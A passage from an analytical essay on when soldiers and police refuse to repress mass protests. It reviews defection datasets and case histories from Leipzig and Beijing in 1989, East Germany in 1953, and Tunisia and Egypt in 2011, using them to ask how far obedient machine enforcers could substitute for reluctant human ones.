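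Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer (2018), in *Mass Protests and the Military*, studied a narrower situation they call the dictator's endgame, in which a mostly peaceful movement demands that the dictator step down, the police fail to contain it, and the dictator turns to the army. They found 40 such endgames between 1946 and 2014 and classified the army's initial response in each. They counted a response as a loyalty shift if the army declined to use large-scale force, whether it joined the protesters or stayed in its barracks.

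| Army's initial response | Endgames | Leader gone within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Repression | 19 | 12 |
| Loyalty shift | 15 | 13 |
| Coup | 6 | 6 |

A coup removes the leader by definition, so the useful comparison is between the first two rows. Leaders fell in 87% of the endgames with a loyalty shift and in 63% of those in which the army cracked down. With 34 cases, a gap that large would turn up by chance about one time in four. The gap is also much smaller than a 46-fold difference in odds would suggest, partly because the police had already failed in every endgame, which leaves a ruler in serious trouble whatever the army does.

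Some of the 12 leaders who fell despite a crackdown lost to their own allies. After the army and police put down a shipyard workers' uprising in Poland in 1970, Wladyslaw Gomulka's Politburo colleagues pushed him out. In Thailand in 1973 and 1992, soldiers fired on the crowds, but each time the king stepped in and the ruler resigned. Obedient machines would have left these rulers just as vulnerable to their allies.

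In other cases the obedience didn't last. Part of Venezuela's armed forces cracked down on the uprising of 1958, but mutinies followed, and the dictator Marcos Pérez Jiménez fled after losing the loyalty of much of the military. Venezuela still appears in the table as repression because that was the initial response. Robotic enforcers might have saved Pérez Jiménez, so not all 12 cases are evidence that enforcers' obedience made no difference.

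### Which forces break with the ruler

Measures that protect a ruler from a coup can make the security forces less reliable in an uprising. *Military Defection*, a policy brief from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (Dahl 2016), reports that security forces were more likely to defect from regimes that had used a broad set of coup-proofing measures. Rival forces resent each other's privileges, and a ruler finds it hard to monitor them all.

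In the endgame data, 28 of the 40 dictators had at least one agency that balanced or spied on the army. The army cracked down for 12 of those 28 dictators and for seven of the other 12. Armies obeyed more often where commanders were selected by ethnicity, region or some other tie to the ruler, cracking down in 11 of those 17 endgames and in eight of the other 23. These are raw counts, and the regimes differed in many other ways.

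Bahrain is one of the 17. Its Sunni royal family had recruited Sunnis from abroad to police a mostly Shia society, so the enforcers in the best-known exception to the 3.5% rule had unusually few ties to the crowd. A single country can't establish that this explains why the uprising failed, but one would expect machines, which would have no such ties, to make uprisings more likely to fail.

The number of rival forces may matter as well as their existence. Philipp Lutscher (2016) found that defection was less likely at a medium level of rivalry than at a low or high one. According to Nennstiel, the evidence that dividing the forces encourages defection is strongest for regimes with more than two effective armed organisations.

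Dworschak (2020), in *Jumping on the Bandwagon*, argues that the effect of dividing a government's forces depends on why it divides them. Some governments want rivals that can check each other, while others want specialists, as in India, where fighting insurgents takes different training from deterring Pakistan. Dworschak analysed 144 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1981 to 2006, with one record per campaign per year, or 928 in all. Since no dataset records governments' motives, Dworschak used each country's underlying risk of a coup as a stand-in and treated divided forces in low-risk countries as specialised.

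Where the risk of a coup was very low, the predicted chance of defection was 76% for a country with a single force and 14% for one with moderate specialisation. At the median level of coup risk, a less extreme case, Dworschak's coefficients imply chances of about 40% and about 16%. Where the risk was very high, dividing the forces probably made defection more likely, as Dahl and Lutscher would predict. More than a third of the records had no value for defection, so Dworschak's model estimated the missing values, but the result also held without those records.

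The largest of these studies, *Personalization of Power and Mass Uprisings in Dictatorships* (Chin, Song and Wright, 2022), measures rulers' personal control over the security forces. It scores every dictatorship from 1946 to 2010 on five signs of that control, including whether the ruler promoted officers for loyalty or had created a personally loyal paramilitary force. Major nonviolent uprisings began in 3.8% of the years in the sample. An increase of one standard deviation in personal control lowered that risk by 1.4 to 1.8 percentage points, more than a third of the average.

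Chin and colleagues also looked at 181 uprisings that did begin. Regimes with more personal control over their forces responded with more repression, though in the longest uprisings this difference disappeared by about the fifth year. The same increase in personal control lowered the yearly chance of a transition to democracy by 1 to 2.3 percentage points, depending on the model. The average chance was about 2%, so the larger estimates are hard to take literally.

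Once protests had begun, personalised forces were also more likely to suffer defections. Chin and colleagues think such forces tend to split because favoured units have much more to lose than sidelined units if the ruler falls. So personalising the forces seems to prevent some uprisings but make the forces less cohesive in those it fails to prevent.

If this carried over to machines, a ruler who bought a favoured robotic force might lose some of the people who would otherwise have obeyed. The president in the opening example needs 60,000 enforcers and can count on 40,000. Machines that do the work of 20,000 would make up the difference, but if they also alienated 10,000 of the 40,000, the president would still be 10,000 short. The machines could also increase obedience by making the regime look stronger. Nennstiel notes that researchers have paid little attention to how new military technology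 affects disobedience, so there is no estimate of either effect.

Conscripts appear more likely than professionals to refuse to repress nonviolent protesters, according to a statistical study by Matthew Cebul and Sharan Grewal (2022) and comparisons of individual countries, both cited by Nennstiel. Conscripts didn't choose the job, and they have less of a career to lose and resemble the wider population more closely. A ruler who replaced conscripts with machines would therefore probably reduce the risk of refusal more per person replaced than one who replaced career soldiers.

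### What "large-scale" means in each dataset

None of these studies reports what share of the enforcers refused. They also define defection differently, so the same event can count in one dataset but not in another.

| Study | What counts as a break with the ruler | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Stephan and Chenoweth | A large-scale, systematic breakdown in carrying out orders, at any point up to the end of the campaign | Routine desertion by individuals |
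| Dworschak, using a later version of the same dataset | Part of the army, police or paramilitaries changes sides and openly supports the campaign in a given year | Standing aside, stalling and quietly deserting |
| Croissant and colleagues | The army as an institution declines to use large-scale force, or stages a coup | Desertion by individuals, refusal by the police and later changes of heart |

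None of the definitions sets a minimum percentage. Dworschak's data could record a defection if 5% of an army openly joined the protesters, but would record none if 40% called in sick and the rest fired on protesters. Croissant and colleagues would record the second case as repression.

Actual cases show the same problem. Stephan and Chenoweth say security forces did not defect in many of the European revolutions of 1989, whereas Croissant and colleagues count Czechoslovakia and East Germany as loyalty shifts because their armies stayed in barracks. Nennstiel, citing Croissant and colleagues, lists South Korea in 1987 among the movements that won without much disobedience, but Croissant and colleagues code it as a loyalty shift in their own data.

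This makes the 48% of nonviolent successes without defection hard to interpret. Some, like South Africa, may have owed little to refusal by enforcers. In others, officers may have stalled, but not in a way researchers would call a systematic breakdown. The definitions can also change a study's conclusions. Stephan and Chenoweth expected nonviolent campaigns to produce more defections than violent ones but found no significant difference. Nonviolent campaigns do show more large-scale disloyalty, but only in measures that account for how many people were disloyal.

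A yes-or-no measure of defection can't capture the differences between its forms. Besides passive defection, Chenoweth's article on the risks of defection distinguishes three kinds of open break. A whole institution can turn on the ruler, which usually amounts to a coup. One faction can break away, which can lead to civil war. Or enforcers can refuse an order without joining the opposition.

A ruler whose police are stalling needs machines that can do their work. If a faction breaks away with its weapons, the ruler loses those forces and also has to fight them, so replacing the defectors one for one would not be enough.

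Researchers seem to think the missing fraction matters. Nennstiel writes that a government's ability to suppress a movement by force depends partly on how many of its forces obey and on the proportion of obedient to disobedient forces. Unshakeably loyal units exist but tend to be small, which limits where and how widely they can operate. Machines could remove that limit if a government could build enough of them.

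### Enforcers who leave because the ruler is losing

Even a dataset with exact percentages might not reveal how much refusal it takes to bring down a ruler, because enforcers tend to abandon rulers they expect to lose. Dworschak calls this bandwagoning, and Sharon Nepstad's comparison of Arab cases similarly treats a regime's apparent fragility as a cause of defection. If soldiers leave because the ruler is about to fall, defection and collapse will be correlated even when defection has no effect.

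An invented example shows how strong the resulting correlation can be. Suppose there are 100 uprisings. In 50 of them the ruler will fall because the treasury is empty, and in the other 50 the ruler will survive. Soldiers can mostly tell which is which, so they defect from 40 of the doomed rulers and five of the safe ones, but their defection doesn't affect any of the outcomes. Rulers would then fall in 40 of the 45 uprisings with defection and in 10 of the 55 without it. The odds of success would be 36 times as high with defection, which is not far from Stephan and Chenoweth's 46.

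The same problem would affect any tipping fraction. If regimes usually fell when 40% of the army had left, that might be the point at which a government can no longer defend itself, or it might be roughly the share of soldiers who had heard that the regime was collapsing by the time the ruler fled. Stephan and Chenoweth counted defections up to the end of each campaign, so soldiers who changed sides in the last hours count the same as those who refused the first order to shoot. In a cascade, the final share of defectors could be several times the share that decided the outcome.

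Stephan and Chenoweth concede that their design ignores differences in the degree of defection and cannot establish causes because it doesn't track the order of events. They used case studies of the Philippines, Burma and East Timor to make up for this. Later researchers have tried to capture the order of events in the statistics themselves. Croissant and colleagues code the army's initial response, which excludes soldiers who abandoned a beaten ruler at the end, but not generals who could see from the start that the ruler was beaten.

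Chin and colleagues measure personal control on 1 January of each year, so that a ruler's reaction to protests later in the year can't affect the score. They also compare regimes with themselves over time, which removes lasting differences between countries, and adjust for repression in the three years before an uprising. For some tests they use instrumental variables, which means finding a factor that affects the outcome only by changing how personalised the forces are, and using only the variation in personalisation that this factor produces. Their results hold up, as do Dworschak's when the explanatory variables come from the previous year.

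These designs strengthen the evidence that the structure of the forces affects how they behave. They don't estimate how refusal affects the ruler's chances, which an automation threshold depends on. Conscription might help estimate that effect, because most countries decide whether to conscript long before a crisis and the policy seems to change how willing soldiers are to refuse. But conscription also gives many civilians military training and relatives in the army, and either could affect an uprising even if no soldiers refused.

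Detailed case histories can at least show who refused before the outcome was clear. Chenoweth's article describes how several senior commanders defected in the Philippines in 1986, and Ferdinand Marcos sent tanks to confront them. Civilians blocked the road. The officer in charge stalled by telling superiors that the troops were still getting into position, and pilots refused to fire on the area. Marcos lost power within days, although he still had tanks and jets.

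The officer and the pilots may already have guessed that Marcos would lose, but their refusal also helped defeat him. Machines couldn't save a ruler who was finished for other reasons, like the one with the empty treasury, however many enforcers they replaced. But if Marcos fell mainly through a cascade of defections, a few machines that carried out the first order might have stopped it. The share of his forces that needed automating could then have been much smaller than the share that eventually deserted him.

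## East Germany and Beijing in 1989

On 9 October 1989, about 8,000 police, soldiers, secret police and militia stood ready in Leipzig, East Germany's second-largest city, to keep demonstrators off the streets. About 70,000 people marched anyway, and the 8,000 let them pass. Four months earlier, Chinese soldiers had fired on crowds to reach the centre of Beijing. Both governments were communist dictatorships facing mostly peaceful protests, and some enforcers in each country refused or stayed away. Historians have traced both cases unit by unit, and parts of the Leipzig case minute by minute, in enough detail to examine how much the refusals mattered.

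### Leipzig before 9 October

The Leipzig marches grew out of Monday prayers for peace at St Nicholas Church. On 25 September about 5,000 people walked along part of the ring road around the city centre, and the police did not intervene. The next day Erich Mielke, head of the secret police (the Stasi), and Helmut Hackenberg, acting head of the ruling party in Leipzig, both concluded that breaking up such crowds would require police equipment on a massive scale (Thomas Ahbe, introduction published by Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education, bpb, 2014).

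Up to 20,000 people marched in Leipzig on 2 October, according to *October 2, 1989*, a page by the Runde Ecke museum in the city's former Stasi headquarters. Police and the workers' militia, a part-time force recruited in factories, tried to block the ring road, but the crowd pushed through. That evening police with helmets, shields, truncheons and dogs attacked another march near St Thomas Church. Demonstrators threw paving stones, and the police arrested 20 people.

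The police were rougher on 7 October, the country's 40th anniversary. They used a water cannon on a crowd that, according to Runde Ecke Leipzig's *October 7, 1989*, at times grew to over 4,000. Ahbe puts the force at six companies of riot police and 739 other officers, who arrested 210 people and held them in stables at a fairground.

Many of these enforcers disliked the work. After 2 October, militia members said officials had been wrong to warn them about hooligans, because the march they saw was disciplined. A riot police conscript recalled having tears in his eyes as he helped clear the square, because the people in front of him were ordinary citizens of all ages. The commander of the riot police stationed in Leipzig reported that his troops were very ready for action but strongly averse to it. Most thought they might be able to break up the gatherings but couldn't solve political problems.

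The commander's two findings are consistent. The police went out again on 7 October and hit people, so a survey of how many enforcers disliked their orders would have greatly overestimated how many would refuse to follow them.

### Who the 8,000 were

By 6 October the police expected up to 50,000 demonstrators the following Monday. *Mit polizeilichen Mitteln ist dieser Erscheinung nicht mehr zu begegnen*, a 1999 newspaper article by the historian Hertle, describes their plan. About 8,000 enforcers were to prevent a crowd from forming. If one formed anyway, they were to split the march, surround each part and arrest the ringleaders. In addition, 5,000 party members and state employees were to mingle with the demonstrators and argue with them.

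No single source gives a full breakdown of the 8,000. The best figures for the police and the Stasi come from Schneider's eyewitness account, *The Triumph of Nonviolence in Leipzig* (1990). Ahbe gives the number of army companies, and Hertle gives militia attendance.

| Type of unit | Strength | Absences and refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Police, including riot police | About 3,000, of whom 1,200 came from other districts | Unconfirmed reports of refusals, without dates |
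| Army companies | 27 for the Leipzig area, or about 2,700 soldiers at full strength | None reported, but the army stayed in the background |
| Stasi | Apparently 1,000 or more | None reported |
| Workers' militia | One battalion and at least five companies | The battalion came in full, while the five companies had 40.2% to 58.3% of their members |

The militia figures are the only firm numbers for disobedience. Hertle writes that half of the militia's fighters had stayed at home or changed sides, but doesn't say how many did each. The German word for these companies means a unit of a hundred. If they actually had 100 members each, about 210 to 300 people were missing, or roughly 3% to 4% of the 8,000.

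*9 October in Leipzig* quotes a letter that the local newspaper had printed three days earlier, in which a militia commander said the unit was willing to protect socialism "with weapon in hand" if necessary. The party had ordered the letter to frighten people. It was a poor guide to what the militia would do, as Kuran's argument about hidden opinions would suggest. The Stasi knew of the problem in general terms. Its reports, published by the Bundesarchiv, the German federal archive, describe many party members and other key supporters of the regime as openly critical of the leadership since September.

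The evidence for refusal among the regular police is weaker. On 27 October the opposition paper telegraph (1989) wrote that nobody knew what had happened to riot police who had refused to hit demonstrators, for example in Berlin and Leipzig. It also mentioned a claim that a court had convicted at least a whole company. A refusal on that scale would be much more serious than the militia's absences, but the paper did not confirm the claim or connect it to 9 October.

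### Who called off the attack

People began leaving the churches at about six o'clock. To officials watching a live video feed in Berlin, tens of thousands of people seemed to appear from every direction within fifteen minutes. Over 70,000 people then formed a march on the ring road.

Accounts of the next few minutes differ. Runde Ecke Leipzig's *October 9, 1989* reports that the Leipzig police chief suggested a retreat, that Hackenberg could not reach the national leader, Erich Honecker, by telephone, and that Hackenberg revoked the order to act at 6.35 pm without asking anyone else. *9 October in Leipzig* similarly reports that the forces withdrew, having received no orders from Berlin to intervene.

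Hertle's account is more detailed and gives Berlin a larger role. At 6.35 pm the police chief, Gerhard Straßenburg, got approval from the interior minister, Friedrich Dickel, for the forces to protect themselves instead of attacking. Hackenberg then ordered them to take no action unless demonstrators attacked them or public buildings. He also phoned Egon Krenz, the member of the national leadership responsible for security, to ask whether the forces should still break up the march at the main station. By the time Krenz called back, the march had passed the station. So Krenz does not seem to have decided the peaceful outcome, though he later claimed credit for it.

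The local party chief acted without the party leadership, but the police had permission from a minister in Berlin. They also had orders to intervene. On 6 October, Dickel and his chief of staff had approved the plan to prevent a demonstration, and on 8 October Honecker repeated that officials must stop any further unrest "from the outset". Straßenburg and Hackenberg needed either permission to disregard those orders or the nerve to do so without it.

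Hertle thinks the unexpected size of the crowd broke the security forces' will to act. The interior ministry's chief of staff, Karl-Heinz Wagner, said the ministry had to accept that it could not push so many people off the ring road. Hertle's explanation is persuasive, although the speed with which the crowd formed may have surprised the security forces as much as its size. The police had planned for up to 50,000 people, or about six per enforcer, but faced nine per enforcer. Once the march had filled the road, it was also too late to carry out the easier part of their plan, which was to stop people gathering.

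Straßenburg's report to Dickel that night is further evidence against a revolt in the ranks. He promised to explain to his forces why the political decision to stay calm had been necessary. If his officers had just refused to attack, he would hardly have needed to persuade them that holding back was right.

Reluctance may still have influenced the decision. Commanders knew about the aversion after 2 October and could see that the militia companies were half empty. On 10 October the political department of the Leipzig police reported a growing view among officers that police methods could no longer deal with the protests, the line that gave Hertle's article its title. But officers might have said this because they sympathised with the demonstrators or because they saw that they were outnumbered. Nobody ordered an attack on the evening of 9 October, so we can't know how many would have refused.

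This makes Leipzig a doubtful example of defection, and Ahbe's account fits poorly with Croissant and colleagues' coding of East Germany as a loyalty shift. The army raised up to 183 companies for police work that autumn, mostly from trainee officers and sergeants, and used 24 of them against protesters in Dresden. It also kept companies on standby in Leipzig on 9 and 16 October, and they took no action because nobody sent them in.

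Machines that took their orders from Straßenburg would have let the march pass too, whereas machines that obeyed Honecker directly might not have.

### The disputed order to shoot

Many people in Leipzig believed on 9 October that the government had given an order to shoot. Schneider reports rumours of gunmen on rooftops, and hospitals did prepare extra beds and thousands of units of blood. Writing in 1990, Schneider could not establish whether a special order existed, but thought the question mattered little because Honecker's secret order 8/89 of 26 September was still in force. That order required officials to prevent "riots" from the start and to act offensively against hostile actions.

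That wording is menacing, but it doesn't mention firearms. The police plan, as Hertle describes it, doesn't mention them either and relied on pushing back the crowd, splitting it up and making arrests. But police officers carried pistols, Mielke had told Stasi staff to keep their service weapons with them at all times, and the drivers of armoured trucks had submachine guns with 60 rounds each. Accounts of the equipment differ in places. Bierbach (2019), in *The peaceful protest that brought down East Germany*, writes that tanks and soldiers with machine guns were on standby, while *9 October in Leipzig* treats the tanks as a rumour.

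The army's role is also disputed. Klein argues in *Die nationale Volksarmee der DDR in der friedlichen Revolution im Herbst 1989* that soldiers saw themselves as a people's army, so they could not have accepted a role inside the country, and that nobody turned weapons on the people. But the army companies in Dresden did have such a role. They had orders not to shoot, but commanders had assembled them so hurriedly that they carried guns on their first night of duty and exchanged them for truncheons only the next morning.

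There was probably neither a general order to fire on the march nor a clear ban on doing so. Honecker signed a new order on 13 October that banned the use of firearms against demonstrators, which would have been less necessary if everyone had already understood that they were not to shoot. Hackenberg's order on 9 October allowed force if demonstrators attacked, so a few thrown bottles might have led to violence. Three opposition groups had printed 30,000 leaflets calling for nonviolence, and six well-known citizens, including three local party secretaries, issued an appeal for calm that the secretaries had not cleared with Berlin.

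### How each Monday's turnout affected the next

About 120,000 people marched in Leipzig on 16 October, and the party leadership removed Honecker the next day. Turnout peaked at more than 300,000 on 6 November, a few days before the Berlin Wall fell.

*The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (Lohmann 1994), the standard analysis of this growth, covers 42 Monday demonstrations from 1989 to 1991. In Lohmann's model, people know from their own experience how bad the regime is, but they don't know what others have experienced. Marching takes effort and can be dangerous, so a large march is evidence that many people are unhappy enough to do it anyway. If turnout is higher than those who stayed at home expected, they conclude that the regime is worse or less popular than they thought, and some of them march the following week.

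How much a march reveals about public discontent depends on who turns up as well as how many. A march of families and shop workers reveals much more than a march of known dissidents, because everybody expects the dissidents to come. Once the extent of discontent was public, the East German regime was no longer viable, and the later demonstrations shrank because people had less to learn from them.

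A small numerical example in Lohmann (1997), in *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?*, shows how strongly turnout can depend on expectations. Ten people would each gain 1 if a revolt succeeded, and it succeeds if at least three take part. Each has a private cost of taking part, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. People join if their cost is below some cutoff *C*. Someone whose cost is exactly *C* must be indifferent, so *C* has to equal the chance that this person's participation is decisive, which happens when exactly two of the other nine join:

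$$36\,C^2(1-C)^7 = C$$

The equation has three solutions between 0 and 1, at *C* = 0, 0.036 and 0.282. At the first, nobody joins. The other two cutoffs imply that the revolt succeeds about 0.5% and about 57% of the time, respectively. The people and what they stand to lose or gain are the same in all three cases, and only their expectations about each other differ.

The force a ruler needs can therefore jump without anyone becoming angrier. Expected turnout is about eight times as high in the third case as in the second. In Leipzig, turnout rose from about 5,000 to 70,000 in two weeks, faster than any government recruits police.

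Lohmann developed the example to criticise the sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp, who explains the protests partly by people's exaggerated belief in their own influence. Opp's evidence was a survey of 1,300 Leipzig residents, and he replied that it reveals more about the protesters than a formal model with unrealistic assumptions. But Lohmann has a good objection to the survey. The interviews took place in late 1990, after the protests had succeeded, and people who have just brought down a government may well remember feeling more influential than they did at the time.

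Another gap in the 1994 model matters more for the refusal check. People in the model don't learn how repressive the regime is from how the police treat them, though Lohmann says in a footnote that a more complex version would allow this. On 9 October, people probably learned a great deal this way. Two journalists secretly filmed the march from a church tower, and West German television broadcast the footage to viewers in the East. According to Bierbach, viewers learned both that many others were protesting and that they could now join without risking their lives. Either lesson could explain why turnout rose to 120,000 a week later, and turnout figures alone can't distinguish between them.

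The decisive crowd was also small by the standard of Chenoweth's 3.5% rule. East Germany had about 16.4 million people, so the 70,000 on the ring road were around 0.4% of the population. Even the country's largest demonstration, in East Berlin on 4 November, drew only half a million people, or about 3%.

### The Soviet troops of 1953

East Germany had faced a much larger revolt in 1953. Strikes over higher work quotas began in East Berlin on 16 June, and protests spread to more than 700 places the next day. Lohmann estimates that 500,000 people took part, while Deutschlandmuseum's *The People’s Uprising in the DDR Badge* gives more than a million. The protesters soon overwhelmed the East German forces, and the Soviet military commander sent in 20,000 soldiers with tanks. The museum estimates that 50 to 100 East Germans died, and other estimates run into the hundreds.

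The East German police failed, but apparently not because they refused to act. Sokolovskii and Govorov (1953) described them as active but poorly armed in *Report from V. Sokolovskii and L. Govorov in Berlin to N.A. Bulganin*, a secret telephone report to the Soviet defence minister. According to German History in Documents and Images, militarised police drove back a crowd at the government headquarters in East Berlin with truncheons and warning shots. The two Soviet marshals blamed the slow response partly on their own side, because its troops were away in summer camps and its staff had not taken the first day's strikes seriously.

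In 1953, the regime's own usable force was close to its nominal force, but both were far below the required force. A foreign army made up the difference, and once its tanks arrived, it hardly mattered whether East German police were willing to shoot. That army is probably the nearest historical equivalent to a force of obedient machines, because its soldiers had no relatives in the crowds, mostly didn't speak the language and answered to someone outside the country.

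The government then worked to avoid needing such help again. *Regime Structures, Intra-Elite Factions and the Problem of Authoritarian Control* shows that the Stasi concentrated its informants in the districts that had unrest in June 1953. East Germany had no mass demonstrations for the next 36 years, so the police rarely received orders that tested them.

Hundreds of thousands of Soviet soldiers were stationed in East Germany in 1989, but they stayed in their barracks. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, was pursuing reforms at home and would not rescue Honecker. The East German government therefore lost its largest reserve, even though no soldier had disobeyed an order.

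The loss of Soviet military backing must also have changed what people expected. A policeman in 1953 could assume that the government would win because the Soviet army supported it. In October 1989 he had to consider that the demonstrators might be in power within months, and that he would then have to answer for what he had done. Demonstrators had less to fear for the same reason, and Lohmann cites evidence that the change in Moscow made protesting less risky. The Soviet army had made the East German police more reliable by being available to intervene, and a force of loyal machines might have the same effect.

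However, a ruler who borrows enforcers depends on the lender. When East Germany relied on Soviet troops in 1953, the power to refuse shifted to Moscow, and in 1989 Moscow refused. A government whose machines ran on another country's software or needed its spare parts would be similarly dependent.

### Beijing and the general who refused

Students had occupied Tiananmen Square in central Beijing for several days when the Chinese leadership decided to impose martial law in May 1989. On 18 May the commanders of the Beijing Military Region summoned General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Group Army, one of China's most prestigious units. They ordered him to send 15,000 armed soldiers and 200 to 300 armoured vehicles. In his handwritten notes from the meeting, Xu recorded a planned total of 50,000 troops.

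Xu objected. A video of the court-martial that followed appeared online in November 2025, and Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025) gives a transcript. Xu told the court that protesters were mixed with ordinary people, that the problem needed a political solution, and that the police should be enough if the government had to use force. According to the indictment, he also said that carrying out such a task could make someone "a sinner of history".

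Xu did not stop the 38th Group Army from taking part. Under pressure from the other commanders, he telephoned the army's political commissar, passed on the order and left it to others to decide who would lead. He told the judges that the unit should carry out the order but that he personally was unwilling to. The defence called this passive non-execution rather than obstruction or incitement. Xu was sentenced to five years in prison, which *The Economist* describes as relatively lenient in *The general who refused to crush Tiananmen’s protesters*.

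The general refused to lead 15,000 of the 50,000 planned troops, or 30%, but his refusal removed only one man from the operation. The 38th Group Army went to Beijing under other leadership and took part in the killing. Counting every soldier under a disloyal commander as a defector would have greatly overstated defections here.

Xu's example did not set off a cascade either, although people heard about it. The prosecutors read out foreign news reports that the commander of the 38th had refused orders, and leaflets from Tiananmen Square that called Xu a hero of democracy. In Granovetter's model, news of a refusal at this level should have pushed some other commanders past their thresholds. A few seem to have stalled. Hong Kong newspapers later quoted a senior general, Yang Baibing, as saying that about 110 officers had seriously breached discipline and 1,400 soldiers had dropped their weapons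 and run away. If those figures are right and all of these men were part of the Beijing operation, less than 1% of the force disobeyed this openly.

The force was by then much larger than the one in Xu's notes. Crowds of Beijing residents had surrounded the first columns that tried to enter the city, and the troops had pulled back. Wu (2017) calculates in *Foreword to ‘The Martial Law Troops of June Fourth’* that the leadership had brought in over 200,000 troops by June. Wu Renhua, a historian who was among the last protesters to leave the square, spent years matching the code numbers of units in official award lists with remarks on veterans' websites. He says in an interview with Cao (2016), *The Historian of the Tiananmen Movement and the June Fourth Massacre*, that the troops came from 14 of China's 24 group armies, plus airborne troops, tanks, artillery, garrison units and armed police.

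Few of the group armies sent all their soldiers, so the figure of 200,000 troops entering Beijing is an estimate, and some other estimates are closer to 300,000. Either figure is far more than clearing the square could have required. The size and mixture of the force make more sense if the leaders doubted some of the units. With troops from four military regions, the operation did not depend on any one army, and commanders who barely knew each other would have found it hard to agree to stand aside. Wu devotes a section of the book to the leadership's measures against coups and mutinies, so the leaders were evidently concerned about the danger.

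On the night of 3 June soldiers fired on protesters and bystanders, mostly on the avenues leading to the square. They killed hundreds of people, and the Communist Party stayed in power. The New York Times' *The Secret Trial of the General Who Refused to Attack Tiananmen Square* reports that some estimates put the death toll in the thousands.

### Why counting protesters per enforcer is not enough

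Comparing the number of protesters with the number of enforcers is tempting because both figures exist for each case.

| Event | Enforcers | Protesters | Protesters per enforcer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Germany, 17 June 1953 | 20,000 Soviet soldiers | 500,000 to over 1 million | 25 to over 50 | Soviet troops crushed the revolt |
| Leipzig, 7 October 1989 | About 1,300 | Over 4,000 | About 3 | Police dispersed the crowd |
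| Leipzig, 9 October 1989 | About 8,000 | At least 70,000 | About 9 | Enforcers let the march pass |
| Beijing, June 1989 | About 200,000 | Up to about 1 million in mid-May | About 5 | Troops cleared the square |

(The figure for 7 October assumes that a riot police company had about 100 members. The one for Beijing uses the largest crowds of the previous month, since nobody counted the people on the streets during the shooting.)

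The number of people one enforcer can disperse depends on how much violence the enforcer is ready to commit. A few dozen soldiers with rifles could scatter a crowd that a line of police with truncheons may be unable to disperse. The three cases from 1989 alone might suggest that enforcers start to lose when protesters outnumber them by somewhere between five and nine to one. The Soviet troops of 1953 faced a far worse ratio and still won within a day or two. They had tanks and were willing to use them, and the crowds were spread over hundreds of places that the soldiers did not have to control all at once.

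The ratio in Leipzig was also partly a choice. Honecker's government had an army of well over 100,000 and kept almost all of it away from the ring road, even though the police expected 50,000 people. Deng Xiaoping, China's top leader, responded to a failed first attempt by sending several times as many soldiers and letting them shoot. Honecker's subordinates let the march go ahead, and his colleagues removed him within eight days. The two cases therefore differed partly in what the leaders were prepared to do and in whether the people between them and the troops would go along with it. News of the killings in Beijing may have made people in Leipzig less willing to go along, because everyone from Hackenberg to the conscripts now knew what a crackdown could look like.

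Usable force also explains more than the ratio does, but only in combination with required force. East Germany had enough usable force for a crowd of 4,000 on 7 October. Two days later, the crowd had grown far beyond what the commanders thought truncheons could handle, so they might have withdrawn even if all 8,000 had been present and willing. In Beijing, some soldiers refused, but even if three quarters of the 200,000 had done so, the leadership would still have had the 50,000 it originally planned to use. Replacing every documented absentee in Leipzig with machines would have added the equivalent of no more than about 300 people, and the march would almost certainly still have gone ahead.

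## The Arab uprisings of 2011 and later revolts

Between December 2010 and March 2011, mass protests broke out in Tunisia, Egypt, Yemen, Libya, Bahrain and Syria. The protesters had similar grievances and copied one another's methods, but the armies reacted differently. Barany (2011), in *The Role of the Military*, counts two armies that backed the revolution (Tunisia and Egypt), two that split (Libya and Yemen) and two that fired on the demonstrators (Bahrain and Syria).

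The large datasets on defection leave out usable force, but there is enough information to estimate it at least roughly for five of these countries. The exception is Yemen, where officers pocketed the pay of soldiers who did not exist (Gaub 2014, *Arab armies*), so even the nominal force is a guess.

### Tunisia and the order to shoot

Tunisia's army is famous for refusing to shoot, but sources disagree about whether it was ordered to. In Barany's account, President Zine el-Abidine Ben Ali ordered the army chief of staff, Rachid Ammar, to deploy troops in support of the police. Ammar refused and put soldiers between the police and the protesters. *A Quiet Revolution* (Grewal 2016) reports that Tunisian officers flatly deny this and say Ben Ali never ordered the army to fire on civilians. According to a former defence minister, Ben Ali asked Ammar to take over the Interior Ministry's operations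 room on 14 January 2011, a few hours before fleeing to Saudi Arabia, and Ammar did so.

The officers may be biased, since many resented the generals who had benefited from Ben Ali's favour. But Ben Ali would hardly have made that request of a general who had just defied him, so Grewal's version seems more likely. In *Des institutions en (r)évolution*, a French study of Tunisia's army and police, Pluta (2026) writes that the high command distanced itself from the crackdown on 7 January. Soldiers still sometimes arrested protesters, or even fired on them, when the police could not cope.

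Amnesty International investigators found evidence that security forces had used lethal force against people who posed no threat, and linked killings to the Public Order Brigade, a riot police unit. The police obeyed for four weeks but collapsed on 14 January. Al Arabiya describes about 70,000 protesters in the capital, police stations on fire, prison revolts and an almost total breakdown of the security forces. Samir Tarhouni, who led a police anti-terrorism unit, later said that he had taken a few officers to the airport that afternoon without orders and stopped the president's in-laws from leaving.

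The failure of the police probably brought Ben Ali down. The army had only 40,500 personnel and mattered mainly because it did not take over police work. Nobody can say how many soldiers would have done so if Ben Ali had ordered them to.

### Egypt's army in 2011 and 2013

Egypt had far more enforcers. Barany cites an estimate that the police and security services employed as many as 1.4 million people, and the armed forces had roughly 450,000 more. The police nevertheless lost control of Cairo on 28 January, the fourth day of the uprising, and withdrew from the streets.

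The army replaced the police but did not commit to either side for two weeks. Some units detained and abused protesters or let the police attack them. But no troops fired on the crowds, and the army let people fill Tahrir Square. On 10 February the generals took control, and President Hosni Mubarak resigned the next day.

Barany thinks many officers and conscripts would have refused an order to shoot, because a conscript army has so many ties to society. That is plausible, but events two years later suggest that refusal depends heavily on who is in the crowd. In July 2013 the army overthrew Mubarak's elected successor, Mohamed Morsi. On 14 August security forces cleared a camp of Morsi's supporters at Rabaa square in Cairo and killed at least 817 people, by Human Rights Watch's count. The police did most of the shooting, with soldiers in support, and there was no known large-scale refusal.

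In 2013 Egypt still had conscripts and most of the same officers as in 2011. But millions of Egyptians had demanded Morsi's removal, and many soldiers and police regarded the movement behind the Rabaa camp as an enemy. An estimate of the usable fraction for one crowd may therefore be badly wrong for another, even in the same country.

### Libya's remaining half

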